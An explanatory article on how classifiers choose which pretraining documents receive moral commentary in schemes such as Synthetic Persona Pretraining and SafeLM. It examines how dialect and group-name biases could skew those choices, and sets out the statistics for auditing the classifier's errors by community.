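# Whose text gets moral commentary when classifiers choose which training documents to annotate

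## What moral commentary in training data is and how documents are chosen for it

Normative annotation adds moral or safety judgements to a language model's training documents, as text or labels. The annotation may be a single marker that means "bad" or several sentences of moral comment. The training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers who want to annotate only some of them use an automated classifier to choose which. Classifiers for offensive or badly written text have a record of misjudging certain dialects, communities and topics. If the same errors affect which documents receive moral commentary, a model could learn skewed judgements about the people who wrote those documents or appear in them.

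Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text, most of it from the web. It picks up grammar, facts and ways of arguing, along with insults and scams. In post-training, developers train the same network further on example conversations, and often with rewards for good answers, until it answers questions and refuses some requests as an assistant should. Nearly all the text a model sees is in pretraining, but it usually acquires its values in post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) argues that this order can leave those values superficial, so that further training can erode them. Normative annotation moves part of the moral teaching into pretraining.

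A classifier here is a model that takes in a text and returns a score, such as a probability of toxicity between 0 and 1 or a severity grade from 0 to 5. Developers then choose a threshold, the score at which a text counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also more text that is harmless. The selecting classifier is the one whose score determines whether a document gets annotated as harmful, and a flagged document is one whose score reaches the threshold.

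### From tags to written reflections

The early form of normative annotation is a pair of tags. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) split web documents into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments. They put a "good" token before each sentence with a toxicity score below a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. When the trained model generated text, they prompted it with the "good" token. In their tiny model (124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network), this method reduced the average toxicity score of the output to 0.0011, from 0.0141 under ordinary pretraining. But Detoxify both tagged the training data and scored the output, so any kind of speech it wrongly rated as toxic would have counted as toxic in both.

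In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tagged only passages that scored as unsafe. For their model SafeLM, they inserted a token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in each of these passages, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. While SafeLM generates an answer, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to produce that token next.

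A safety verdict is a little longer than a tag. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, split every document at sentence ends into segments of up to about 100 words. A small safety classifier then added a verdict after each segment, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an "Unsafe" verdict they also inserted the end-of-text token, so that the model would learn to stop there. Because every segment gets a verdict, there is no need to choose which documents to annotate, and the classifier's mistakes lead to wrong verdicts rather than wrong choices of document.

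The most elaborate form of moral commentary is the reflection, a short first-person moral comment that developers insert into a training document. A language model, called the generator, writes it by following a constitution, a written list of the values that the commentary must apply (some of the prompts call it the charter). Tags and verdicts have a fixed vocabulary, so at worst a harmless text is labelled "unsafe". A generator writing freely can name the people in a text, characterise how they talk and say which value they have violated. Reflections can therefore teach a model more than tags and verdicts can, but their errors can also do more damage.

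### How Synthetic Persona Pretraining works

Synthetic Persona Pretraining, published in August 2026 by a team centred on the Swiss university EPFL, is the fullest public example of written reflections. It builds on the idea of a persona, the traits, values and style that stay constant across everything one speaker writes. A model predicts text better if it can infer the speaker, so on this view pretraining teaches it to imitate many personas, and post-training assembles the assistant from parts of them. Minder and colleagues wanted to write one well-specified persona into the pretraining text from the start and attach the assistant to it afterwards.

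They began with about 500 million documents (500 billion tokens) from Dolma 3, an openly available training corpus of mostly web text. They scored every document with a classifier that Maini and colleagues released, which learned to grade from another language model's labels. The grades are safe (0), minimal (1), mild (2), moderate (3), significant (4) and severe (5). In the larger pool from which the team drew its documents, 77.4% of distinct documents scored 0, 17.9% scored 1 or 2, and 4.7% scored 3 or more.

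Every document that scored 3 or higher received a reflection. These documents came to 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the corpus. Dolma 3 repeats some documents two to seven times because its makers rated them as high quality. The team scored each repeated document once, applied that score to all its copies and had the generator write a new reflection for each copy, so one wrong score can produce several unwarranted comments.

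If the team had annotated only flagged documents, the persona would have commented only on harmful text. To prevent this, they added a "benign" sample of unflagged documents, drawn at random, with the same total number of tokens as the flagged ones. "Benign" here means only that the score fell below 3, so the sample includes documents that scored 1 or 2. Together, the two groups contain 51.4 million annotated documents, about 10% of the corpus. Every flagged document got a comment, while these figures imply a chance of roughly one in seventeen for unflagged text, counting by tokens.

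The generator was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its instructions contained writing guidelines and the constitution, which has 35 articles in six domains ranging from dignity and rights to governance and power. The generator was instructed to write in the first person, refer to something specific in the text and cite articles by number. For harmless text, it was to write one very short sentence saying that nothing was at stake. The published prompt has no place for the classifier's score, so the generator had to assess each document without it.

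The team picked a random insertion point in each document. Points in the first fifth were less likely to be chosen, because a comment there would have little context, and all later points were equally likely. The generator received only the text before the insertion point, so a comment on a quoted insult can appear before the author's response to it. Comments averaged 53 tokens, with a cap of 128, and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

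In the training text a special token that stands for the assistant precedes each reflection. The model learns to predict the words of the document and the words of the reflection, but gets no practice in producing the special token itself. The team also arranged the computation so that the rest of the document, after the interruption, takes no account of the reflection. Pretraining on an ordinary document raises log p(document), the log-probability that the model gives to its words. On an annotated document it raises

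log p(document) + log p(reflection | text up to the insertion point, assistant token).

The model would have learned the first term anyway. The second term is added, and the model learns from it what sort of comment the assistant makes on each sort of text.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) published 2,000 documents with their scores and reflections in the dataset *reflection sample 2k*. The documents come from a pilot batch of ten million on which the team trained smaller models before the full run. One of the flagged documents, an old newspaper report from the Bosnian war, describes hardline foreign mujahedin operating a few miles from a British base. It scored 3. Its reflection cites article 2.1, on physical safety, and says that the fighters' arrival with heavy anti-tank rockets raises concerns about protecting life and limb in conflict zones. A university Q&A page on visas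 for visiting scholars, from the benign sample, scored 0. Its reflection says only that the extension procedures raise no ethical concerns.

The two examples show the intended division of labour, and also how loosely "harmful" can apply. The Bosnian report is plain journalism, and the comment on it contains no criticism of the reporter. Comments on the benign sample can also raise concerns. A page about a cancer drug scored 0, but its reflection raises doubts about whether the medical claims are accurate.

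To choose the generator, six members of the team wrote 120 reviews of 83 trial reflections. They used the reviews to tune the instructions of a second language model, Kimi K2.5, until its decisions to accept or reject a reflection matched theirs about 80% of the time. This automated judge then compared four candidate generators on the same 5,000 documents, grading their reflections on relevance, specificity, use of the constitution, and voice. It accepted 95.4% of the winner's reflections. This high acceptance rate is evidence that the reflections were on topic and in the right format, but none of the four criteria measures whether the generator treated comparable texts by different groups of people alike.

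The team trained five versions of its largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. The first had no intervention. The second learned nothing from the flagged documents, as if they had been deleted. The third received the reflections throughout pretraining, the fourth only in its closing phase, and the fifth in both. All five then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, in which the same generator had written answers that followed the persona's manner and cited the constitution. The team calls this step persona binding and reports that the benefits for the finished assistant's values depend on it.

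The computation required helps explain why the pipeline uses a classifier to select documents. Scoring a pool more than twice the size of the final corpus took about 579 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one specialised processor). Writing the 51.4 million reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly double the 6,300 needed for a full pretraining run of one 3-billion-parameter model. At the same rate, reflections on all 500 million documents would have taken well over 120,000 GPU-hours. A small model giving one-word verdicts can cover every document, but written comments have to be limited to a selection, at least when they take this much computation.

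### Why developers annotate instead of deleting

The older remedy for harmful training text is to remove it, but developers have found that this has drawbacks. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that heavy filtering weakens a model's abilities and can amplify existing social biases by making the data less diverse. When Maini and colleagues trained only on text with a safety score of 0, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against the model rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. They attribute this to the fact that a model trained without unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. Li and colleagues found in experiments in an artificial medical world that a model can piece together harmful answers from harmless facts, so even a perfectly clean corpus would not be enough.

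### What a wrong score does

A classifier can make two kinds of error, and the usual measures of error are easiest to understand with counts. The numbers below are invented, but their proportions are roughly those of a web corpus, where harmful documents are rare.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Total | 450 | 9,750 | 10,200 |

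The 300 harmless documents in the flagged column are false positives, and the 50 harmful documents the classifier missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, here 150 out of 450, or 33%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the classifier flags, here 300 out of 10,000, or 3%.

The classifier flags only 3% of harmless documents, yet two thirds of the documents it flags are harmless, because the corpus contains so much harmless text. Precision, the share of flagged documents that are flagged correctly, is useful to someone reviewing them. A person whose harmless writing is in the corpus would care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that their text gets flagged. Calculating that rate also requires knowing how many harmless documents the classifier didn't flag, which can't be learned from the flagged documents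 alone.

An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between communities. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 harmless documents come from one community, and that 90 of the 300 false positives are theirs. Their false positive rate is 9%, nearly four times the 2.3% rate for everyone else. Adding a benign sample like the one Minder and colleagues use would narrow the gap. If developers draw another 450 documents at random from the unflagged ones, about 13% of the community's harmless documents receive some kind of comment, compared with about 7% of the others, which is roughly a factor of two. These rates don't measure whether the comments are equally mild for both groups.

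The effect of a false positive depends on how the score is used. A deletion filter removes the document, so the model learns nothing from it. An annotation pipeline keeps the document and adds a moral comment, and the model learns from both. For example, a classifier might wrongly give a score of 3 to a harmless post in African American English, the rule-governed varieties of English spoken in many Black American communities. With filtering, the model would see slightly less of the dialect. With annotation, it would see the dialect followed by a first-person remark on its moral standing, in the voice that the assistant will later use as its own.

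That remark need not be hostile. In the public sample, a fragment of a web server's log containing only identifiers and an address has a score of 5, the most severe grade. The generator wrote that the raw data raised no ethical obligations. A comment like this does little harm and may even teach the model that such text is unobjectionable. The damage from a false positive therefore depends on whether the generator corrects the classifier's mistake or builds on it. Server logs are an easy case because they don't reflect anyone's way of speaking.

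False negatives differ less between the two schemes. Harmful text that a deletion filter misses stays in the corpus, and so does harmful text that the selecting classifier misses, without a comment unless the random draw picks it. Minder and colleagues set their threshold with this in mind. They had checked and found that most flagged documents were less harmful than their scores implied, but they kept the threshold at 3 because a false positive only adds a reflection to benign text, whereas a false negative gets no intervention. The argument is sound as long as a reflection on benign text does no harm. It is weaker if those reflections find fault with the writing and are added to some people's work more often than others'.

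Most of what researchers know about such unevenness comes from studies of filters that delete text. Those studies can indicate whose text a classifier is likely to flag by mistake, but they don't show what a model learns when the text stays in the training data with a wrong comment attached.

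## Tracing what the selecting classifier was taught to flag

A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels, and it also picks up anything else that distinguishes the texts labeled harmful from the rest. An audit therefore starts with the labeling rules, who or what assigned the labels, and which texts received them. Minder and colleagues used the SafeLM classifier, which has two parts. An embedding model with 434 million parameters, gte-large, turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a small output layer converts those numbers into a grade from 0 to 5.

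### The grading rules

To get training labels, Maini and colleagues had a language model grade web texts by how suitable they are for public use, schools and general audiences. Their instructions describe each grade by example, and the model assigns the highest grade that applies.

| Grade | What earns it, in brief |
|---|---|
| 0 | Respectful language, no adult themes, violence or illegal activity |
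| 1 | Mild profanity, slang, casual mention of stressful topics |
| 2 | Minor insults, amateur medical or legal advice, brief mention of politics or religion |
| 3 | Stereotypes and group insults without aggression, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence, brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Strong profanity, slurs, conspiracy theories, encouragement of self-harm |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for crimes, personal data disclosed without consent |

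Text can be unsuitable for a general audience without being morally wrong. A labeller that follows the rules perfectly can give a 3 to a sober news report that mentions weapons, which may be why the Bosnian war report in the public sample of reflections scored 3. The line about personal data may also explain why the web server's log scored 5. A community whose newspapers cover police shootings or suicide prevention will get more 3s than one that writes about gardening. An auditor who treats these rules as ground truth would count none of those 3s as errors.

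Slang alone scores only 1, below the threshold that Minder and colleagues use. Slurs and strong profanity can score 4. The instructions mention context and tone, but not dialect, quotation or reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group now use among themselves).

### The labels and the training texts

It is unclear which language model did the labelling. Maini and colleagues name GPT-4 in their abstract, but GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, when describing the method and the test set. Anyone reproducing the labels would need to know which they used. The abstract also reports 10,000 labelled training examples, whereas the appendix lists a mixture of 39,000 texts.

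Of these, 30,000 are random texts from FineWeb, a public corpus of web pages, many of which had already passed simple toxicity filters. Because FineWeb is mostly clean, Maini and colleagues added 9,000 toxic texts to get a stronger filter. They took 3,000 posts from the anonymous message board 4chan, spread evenly over 24 categories of unsafe content, and 3,000 comments labeled "toxic" in a public dataset by Jigsaw, a Google unit. The last 3,000 are toxic statements about minority groups, from the dataset Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues built for *ToxiGen* (2022). The paper doesn't state how the added texts were graded on the scale from 0 to 5.

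The mixture is lopsided in style as well as content. Nearly all the safe examples are web pages, while most of the unsafe ones are forum posts, comments and single sentences. The classifier could have learned to treat short or informal writing as a warning sign in itself. It would then be more likely to flag text from any community that appears on the web mainly through casual posts.

Maini and colleagues also gave unsafe examples far more weight in training. For a text with grade y, the penalty that training tries to minimise is

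w × (−log p(y | text)),

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct grade. For the larger embedding models, including gte-large, the weight w is 100 for grades 1 to 5, against 1 for grade 0. The effect is easiest to see with only two classes, safe and unsafe. If texts of a certain kind are unsafe with probability q, the average penalty is lowest when the classifier reports the probability of "unsafe" as

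100q / (100q + 1 − q).

For q = 1% this comes to about 50%, so a kind of text that is harmless 99 times out of 100 is borderline. The calculation is more complicated with six grades. The weight pushes doubtful texts away from 0 but doesn't favour a 3 over a 1, so how far up the scale they go depends on how closely they resemble the graded examples.

### Why its makers preferred recall

Maini and colleagues tested their candidate classifiers on held-out web texts that GPT-4o-mini had graded. When grades of 1 and above counted as unsafe, gte-large had a recall of 0.885, meaning it caught 88.5% of the unsafe texts. At 3 and above, the threshold that matters for the reflections, its recall was 0.656, so it missed about a third of the texts with those grades.

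Maini and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high. Averaged over the six grades, gte-large scored 0.453, which is modest but the best of the models they compared. All these numbers measure agreement with another language model. Maini and colleagues don't break them down by dialect or group, and they don't report precision separately. A later audit by Minder and colleagues found that precision was low.

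The preference for recall made sense for Maini and colleagues, who wanted to keep unsafe text out of a training set. A missed harmful page would end up in that set, whereas a false alarm did little harm because their pipeline rewrote much of the flagged text instead of discarding it. For their own data they raised recall further by taking the higher of two grades, one from a smaller embedding model and one from the language model Qwen 2.5-7B. Recall at 3 and above rose to 0.748, and F1 fell to 0.362. They noted that other applications might do better to favour F1. Annotation is arguably one of them, since the difference between a 1 and a 4 matters there. Minder and colleagues use gte-large alone, which avoids the extra false alarms from taking the higher grade but keeps the weight of 100.

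### When raters take dialect for offence

Bias can enter through the labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using a model based on the locations of 60 million tweets and US census data. The more a tweet's words resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (correlation 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35).

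They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the "offensive" labels wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, against 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. For "abusive" the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. An error here means a disagreement with the raters' labels, so these errors add to any bias already in the labels. The 46.3% isn't a rate for tweets in general, because the collectors had searched for terms from a hate-speech lexicon. But when Sap and colleagues ran both classifiers on 56 million other tweets, those in African American English were still more than twice as likely to be flagged as offensive or abusive. This comparison assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a similar result by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who found systematic racial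 bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

An experiment by Sap and colleagues on the raters points to part of the cause. Crowd workers judged 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third had instructions to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers answered "yes" to whether the tweet could offend anyone 42.5% of the time with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race. The tweets were the same in each condition, so the text alone didn't determine the answers. Some workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, and three quarters of them were White. Neither point makes the original labels more reliable, since other crowd workers had assigned those without information about dialect or race.

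Recruiting a more diverse group of raters may not solve the problem. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts and another 173 people rate 571 posts. Black and White raters did not differ in how offensive they found posts in African American English, so what raters know about a dialect may matter more than their race. In the larger set, raters with conservative or traditionalist views found posts in the dialect somewhat more offensive, but the smaller set showed no such link. Attitudes had a much stronger effect on ratings of anti-Black posts, which people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Raters' attitudes can therefore lead to missed harm as well as false alarms.

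It is unclear how much of this applies to the SafeLM classifier. Its training data includes human ratings of the Jigsaw comments, but a language model graded the web texts. Like the workers who saw only the text, that model was given no information about dialect. An auditor could have it grade a few hundred harmless posts in African American English twice, once with the original instructions and once with an added line naming the dialect. If the grades fell in the second round, the original labels would have the same weakness as the crowd workers' labels.

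### When a group's name becomes a signal

Bias can also arise when every label is correct. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic, and if the same holds for the training set, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

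0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%.

A model that treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity would have been right more than half the time on its training data. "Queer" and "homosexual" were also over-represented among the toxic examples, but "atheist" was not.

To test whether this imbalance caused the bias, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. They chose passages of matching length, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages. They then put many identity terms into the same template sentences, half of them toxic, and summed how far each term's false positive rate lay from the overall rate:

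Σ |FPR − FPR for the term|.

The targeted passages reduced this sum by about 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments, while the random passages did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the imbalance was a cause of the bias, though most of the unevenness remained.

### What ToxiGen's toxic half may have taught

Hartvigsen and colleagues designed ToxiGen to prevent this problem. They had the language model GPT-3 write 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups, with roughly equal numbers of toxic and benign statements for each. For example, ToxiGen has 10,563 toxic and 10,367 benign statements about Jewish people, whereas over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people in an older dataset they cite were toxic. They also avoided obvious cues, so 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs.

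Maini and colleagues sampled only the toxic half, which undoes the balance. The lack of swearwords adds to the problem, because a group's name is then one of the few words that many of the toxic statements share. The size of the imbalance depends on how often ordinary web pages name the same groups. Suppose all 3,000 ToxiGen statements name one of the 13 groups and none of the 4chan or Jigsaw texts do.

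| FineWeb texts that name a group | Number out of 30,000 | Share of group-naming texts from a toxic source |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 91% |
| 5% | 1,500 | 67% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 50% |
| 33% | 10,000 | 23% |

Of the 39,000 texts, 23% come from a toxic source. Assuming that 1% of ordinary pages name a group, a text that names a group is about four times as likely as the average text to come from a toxic source. This imbalance would disappear only if a third of ordinary pages named a group. Mentions of groups on 4chan or in the Jigsaw comments would make it larger.

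The groups that ordinary web pages mention least should have the most false positives. A random sample contains about 230 toxic statements about each group. If 10% of FineWeb pages mention women, toxic statements make up only 7% of the texts that mention them, so the word "women" is not evidence of toxicity. If 0.1% of the pages mention Native Americans, toxic statements make up 88% of the texts that mention them.

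All of this is a hypothesis about the classifier, based on its list of ingredients and some assumed rates, and it could be wrong for several reasons. The embedding model had already learned from a large amount of general text before its training on safety grades, so it may distinguish a statement that praises a group from one that insults it. The classifiers studied by Dixon and colleagues, and by Sap and colleagues in 2019, were simpler. The final training of gte-large was also light, with five passes over the data at a very low learning rate. But pretraining doesn't guarantee that a classifier will make this distinction. Hartvigsen and colleagues show harmless sentences about minorities that several classifiers, including some built on pretrained language models, rated as hateful. They picked those sentences to illustrate the failure, so the examples don't show how common it is.

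Labels from a language model could also help. If the model gave a 0 to web pages that discuss a minority respectfully, those pages would be counterexamples to the toxic statements. But in the 1% case there are at most 300 such pages, each with a weight of 1, against 3,000 statements with a weight of 100 each. Some language models also label poorly. When Maini and colleagues tried smaller ones, a version of Llama gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Better labelling would not remove the imbalance either. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can learn spurious links between a dialect and abuse even from perfect labels, and the same reasoning applies to the names of groups.

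An auditor could test whether group names raise the public classifier's scores by running it on the benign half of ToxiGen and recording, for each group, the share of statements that score 3 or higher. People should check the statements first, since the labels come from the prompts given to GPT-3 and some will be wrong. A high share alone would not show that the names are responsible, because the classifier may have learned to recognise ToxiGen's style. The statements average 90 characters, far shorter than a typical web page. The auditor should therefore replace each group's name with a neutral one, such as "gardeners" or "people from my town", and score the statements again. If the scores fall, the name was responsible, and if they stay high, the style is the more likely cause.

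A second experiment would show whether the sampling caused the problem. It would retrain the classifier with 3,000 benign ToxiGen statements added and, as Dixon and colleagues did, train a control version with 3,000 random harmless texts instead. If only the benign ToxiGen statements reduce false positives for the rarely mentioned groups, the missing half of the dataset was the cause, and adding it would be an easy fix.

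## Measuring the classifier's errors for each group

Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, regrade documents from their own corpus that the classifier had flagged. The results are more direct evidence of the classifier's errors than the list of its training data.

### What the published audit found

The classifier flagged 4.7% of the distinct documents in the pool, giving 2.7% a score of 3, 1.0% a 4 and 1.0% a 5. Minder and colleagues had Claude re-grade 975 of the documents with a 5. Claude confirmed the grade for only 2.7% of them, about 26 documents, and gave 61% a 0 or a 1, which the team counts as benign. Claude also re-graded a sample of 1,000 documents with a 3 or a 4. It lowered 85% of the 3s and 98% of the 4s, and raised only three documents to a 5.

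Typical false positives were WHOIS records (public entries on who registered a web domain), piracy keywords, search-engine spam, source code, and safety data sheets (descriptions of a chemical's hazards).

The team doesn't report how many flagged documents fell below 3, the threshold for a reflection, but its figures give a minimum for each score. Every 3 that Claude lowered fell below the threshold. A lowered 4 may have become a 3, which still counts as harmful, so the minimum for the 4s is zero. For the 5s, the minimum is 61%, the share that Claude graded 0 or 1.

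| Classifier's score | Share of distinct documents | Below 3 on re-grading, at least | Below 3 on re-grading, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 0% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 61% | 97% |

The minimum for all flagged documents is therefore

(2.7 × 0.85 + 1.0 × 0 + 1.0 × 0.61) / 4.7 ≈ 62%,

and the same sum with the last column gives a maximum of about 90%. Precision at the threshold is then somewhere between 10% and 38%. The wrongly flagged documents amount to between 2.9% and 4.2% of the pool. Since nearly all web documents are harmless, the overall false positive rate is also about 3% to 4%.

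This calculation assumes that the audited documents were a random sample of those with each score, and that Claude's grades are correct. The second assumption is less certain because the team's account of the audit doesn't include the instructions Claude followed. If Claude used a narrower definition of harm than the one in the classifier's grading rules, some of the lowered grades reflect that difference and not a mistake by the classifier.

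The audit breaks down false positives by type of document but not by dialect or community. The errors it lists are on documents such as safety data sheets, which have no dialect. Those errors could be spread evenly across communities, while a smaller number of errors on ordinary people's writing fall mostly on a few. The team also acknowledges that the audit can't measure false negatives, because both samples came from flagged documents.

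In a reply to readers of an earlier blog post, Minder and colleagues wrote that filtering at this threshold "captures a large majority of toxic data", but they gave no measurement. The nearest available figure comes from Maini and colleagues, who measured a recall of about two thirds on other web texts. The unflagged part of the corpus is so large that even a low rate of harmful documents in it would matter. If 1% of unflagged documents were harmful, they would make up 0.95% of the pool. Correctly flagged documents make up at most 1.8%, so the classifier would miss at least a third of all harmful documents.

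### Why flag rates alone can't show bias

Suppose a share h of a group's documents is harmful, the classifier detects a share d of those, and its false positive rate for the group is f. The group's selection rate, the share of its documents that the classifier flags, is

s = h × d + (1 − h) × f.

In a hypothetical example, 2% of the documents in each of two groups are harmful, and the classifier detects 70% of them. Its false positive rate is 3% for group A and 9% for group B. A benign sample then adds 5% of each group's unflagged documents to those selected for annotation, close to the rate Minder and colleagues used.

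| Share of the group's documents | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Harmless and flagged | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| All flagged | 4.3% | 10.2% |
| Added by the benign sample | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| All annotated | 9.1% | 14.7% |

Flagged documents make up about 48% of group A's annotated text and 69% of group B's, so the benign sample doesn't remove the skew.

An auditor who knew only the two selection rates couldn't tell whether the gap came from a biased classifier or a real difference in the documents. If the false positive rate were 3% for both groups but 10.8% of group B's documents were harmful, the classifier would still flag 10.2% of group B's documents. To tell the two explanations apart, the auditor needs an independent judgement of which documents are harmful.

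Selection rates are also almost useless for detecting missed harm. If the classifier detected only 40% of group B's harmful documents, perhaps because it didn't recognise insults in the group's dialect, the selection rate would fall only from 10.2% to 9.6%.

### Finding or inferring the groups

A group can consist of the people who wrote a text, the people it describes, or everyone who writes on a topic. Groups defined by topic are the easiest to audit. The dataset *Dolma3* lists each document's topic, format, web domain and quality score, although some rows have no topic, and it has no column for dialect or community. Each row of the public *reflection sample 2k* has a document identifier that links it to *Dolma3*, so an outside auditor should be able to match safety scores with these labels. About half of that sample is flagged by design, so the auditor would have to reweight it to estimate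 rates for the corpus.

An auditor could use web domains to find text from particular communities, for example by listing Black newspapers or forums for gay teenagers. The auditor could then compare documents from those sites with documents from similar sites for a general readership. This method identifies the audience more reliably than the author, and it misses community members who write elsewhere.

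For dialect, auditors usually use a second classifier that predicts the group from the words of the text. Its mistakes can shrink or inflate the measured gap. Suppose 40% of the harmless documents it assigns to group B belong to group A. The auditor would then measure a false positive rate of 0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 3% = 6.6% for group B, instead of 9%. Now suppose the second classifier finds only half of group B's harmless documents, those with the most dialect features, and the selecting classifier wrongly flags 14% of these and 4% of the rest. The true rate is still 9%, but the auditor would measure 14%.

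Researchers on lending and other automated decisions have run into this problem because they often have to infer people's race from surnames and addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) explains mathematically why such methods had overestimated disparities. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes earlier work in which a more accurate group classifier did not always give a better estimate of the disparity. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that when the group is known only through such proxies, the data can't determine a single value for many common measures of disparity. An auditor in this position should report a range, and have speakers of the dialect check a sample of the labels to narrow it.

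Another option is to avoid inference and write each text in two versions that differ only in dialect. If the scores differ, the dialect is responsible, provided that the rewriting hasn't changed the meaning or produced sentences nobody would say. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reduces this risk by keeping only pairs that human annotators found natural and on which the tested model's predictions were stable. It also identifies the dialect features that trigger the bias most strongly, chiefly negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Paired texts are good for finding a cause, but they can't show how often the error occurs in the corpus, because that depends on what people posted.

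### Sampling on both sides of the threshold

Running the classifier is cheap, so an auditor can score all of a group's documents and know its selection rate s almost exactly. Judging whether a document is harmful is the expensive step. It should cover a random sample of flagged documents, to estimate the share a that is harmless, and one of unflagged documents, to estimate the share b that is harmful. The group's false positive rate and detection rate follow:

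f = s·a / [s·a + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

d = s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)·b]

Sampling the two sides separately greatly reduces the reading. An auditor who sampled harmless documents at random would need about 240 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between false positive rates of 3% and 9%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a gap between 3% and 4% would take about 5,300 per group. If the auditor instead judges 400 flagged documents per group and already knows s, the margin of error on the false positive rate is about 0.2 percentage points for group A and 0.4 for group B, which is small enough to detect even the smaller gap.

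Missed harm is much harder to measure. In the example, only 0.67% of group B's unflagged documents are harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about seven. Finding seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%, which puts the detection rate between 52% and 85%. The auditor can narrow this range by judging more of the documents that scored 1 or 2, where near misses are likely, and weighting the results to match the corpus. The sample must still include some documents that scored 0, because a classifier that performs poorly on a dialect could give a 0 to the worst insults in that dialect.

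Anyone could make a first estimate of how often the classifier misses harm across the whole corpus by grading the roughly 1,000 unflagged documents already in the public sample. But few of those documents are likely to be in any one dialect.

These margins assume that the documents are independent. Fifty posts from one forum share a style and often an author, so they carry less information than one post from each of fifty forums. The auditor should limit the number of documents from each site or account for the grouping by site when calculating the margins. Choosing the groups in advance also helps, because about two of every 40 comparisons with no real gap will look significant at the 5% level by chance.

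### Choosing a judge that doesn't share the bias

These estimates all treat the reference judge's decisions as correct, so a judge with the same bias as the classifier can hide that bias. In the example, 8.8% of group B's documents are harmless but flagged. Suppose the judge wrongly agrees with two thirds of those flags and is otherwise always right. The measured false positive rate for group B would fall from 9% to 3.2%, almost the same as group A's, and the share of its documents counted as harmful would rise from 2% to 7.9%. An auditor would clear the classifier and conclude that group B writes four times as much harmful text.

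Language models are convenient judges, but evidence suggests many have biases of this kind. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested which adjectives ten models, from Western, East Asian, Middle Eastern and European developers, associate with speakers of different dialects. Nine had elevated negative associations with African American English when the speaker was a prospective neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a roommate. Choosing a judge from a different country or company therefore doesn't protect against this bias.

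A model could associate certain traits with a speaker without misjudging the speaker's text. A closer parallel comes from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would probably like them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores with human preferences on paired texts. The models were 4% less accurate on average for African American English than for mainstream White English, and they often scored the mainstream version higher. This drop in accuracy is much smaller than the error in the example above, but the task was to compare answers rather than to detect harm.

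Nobody has published a test of Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of harm across dialects. Minder and colleagues also used the model to revise the instructions of the automated judge that chose the generator. Any systematic error in its judgments could therefore have affected both the audit of the classifier and the standard for good reflections.

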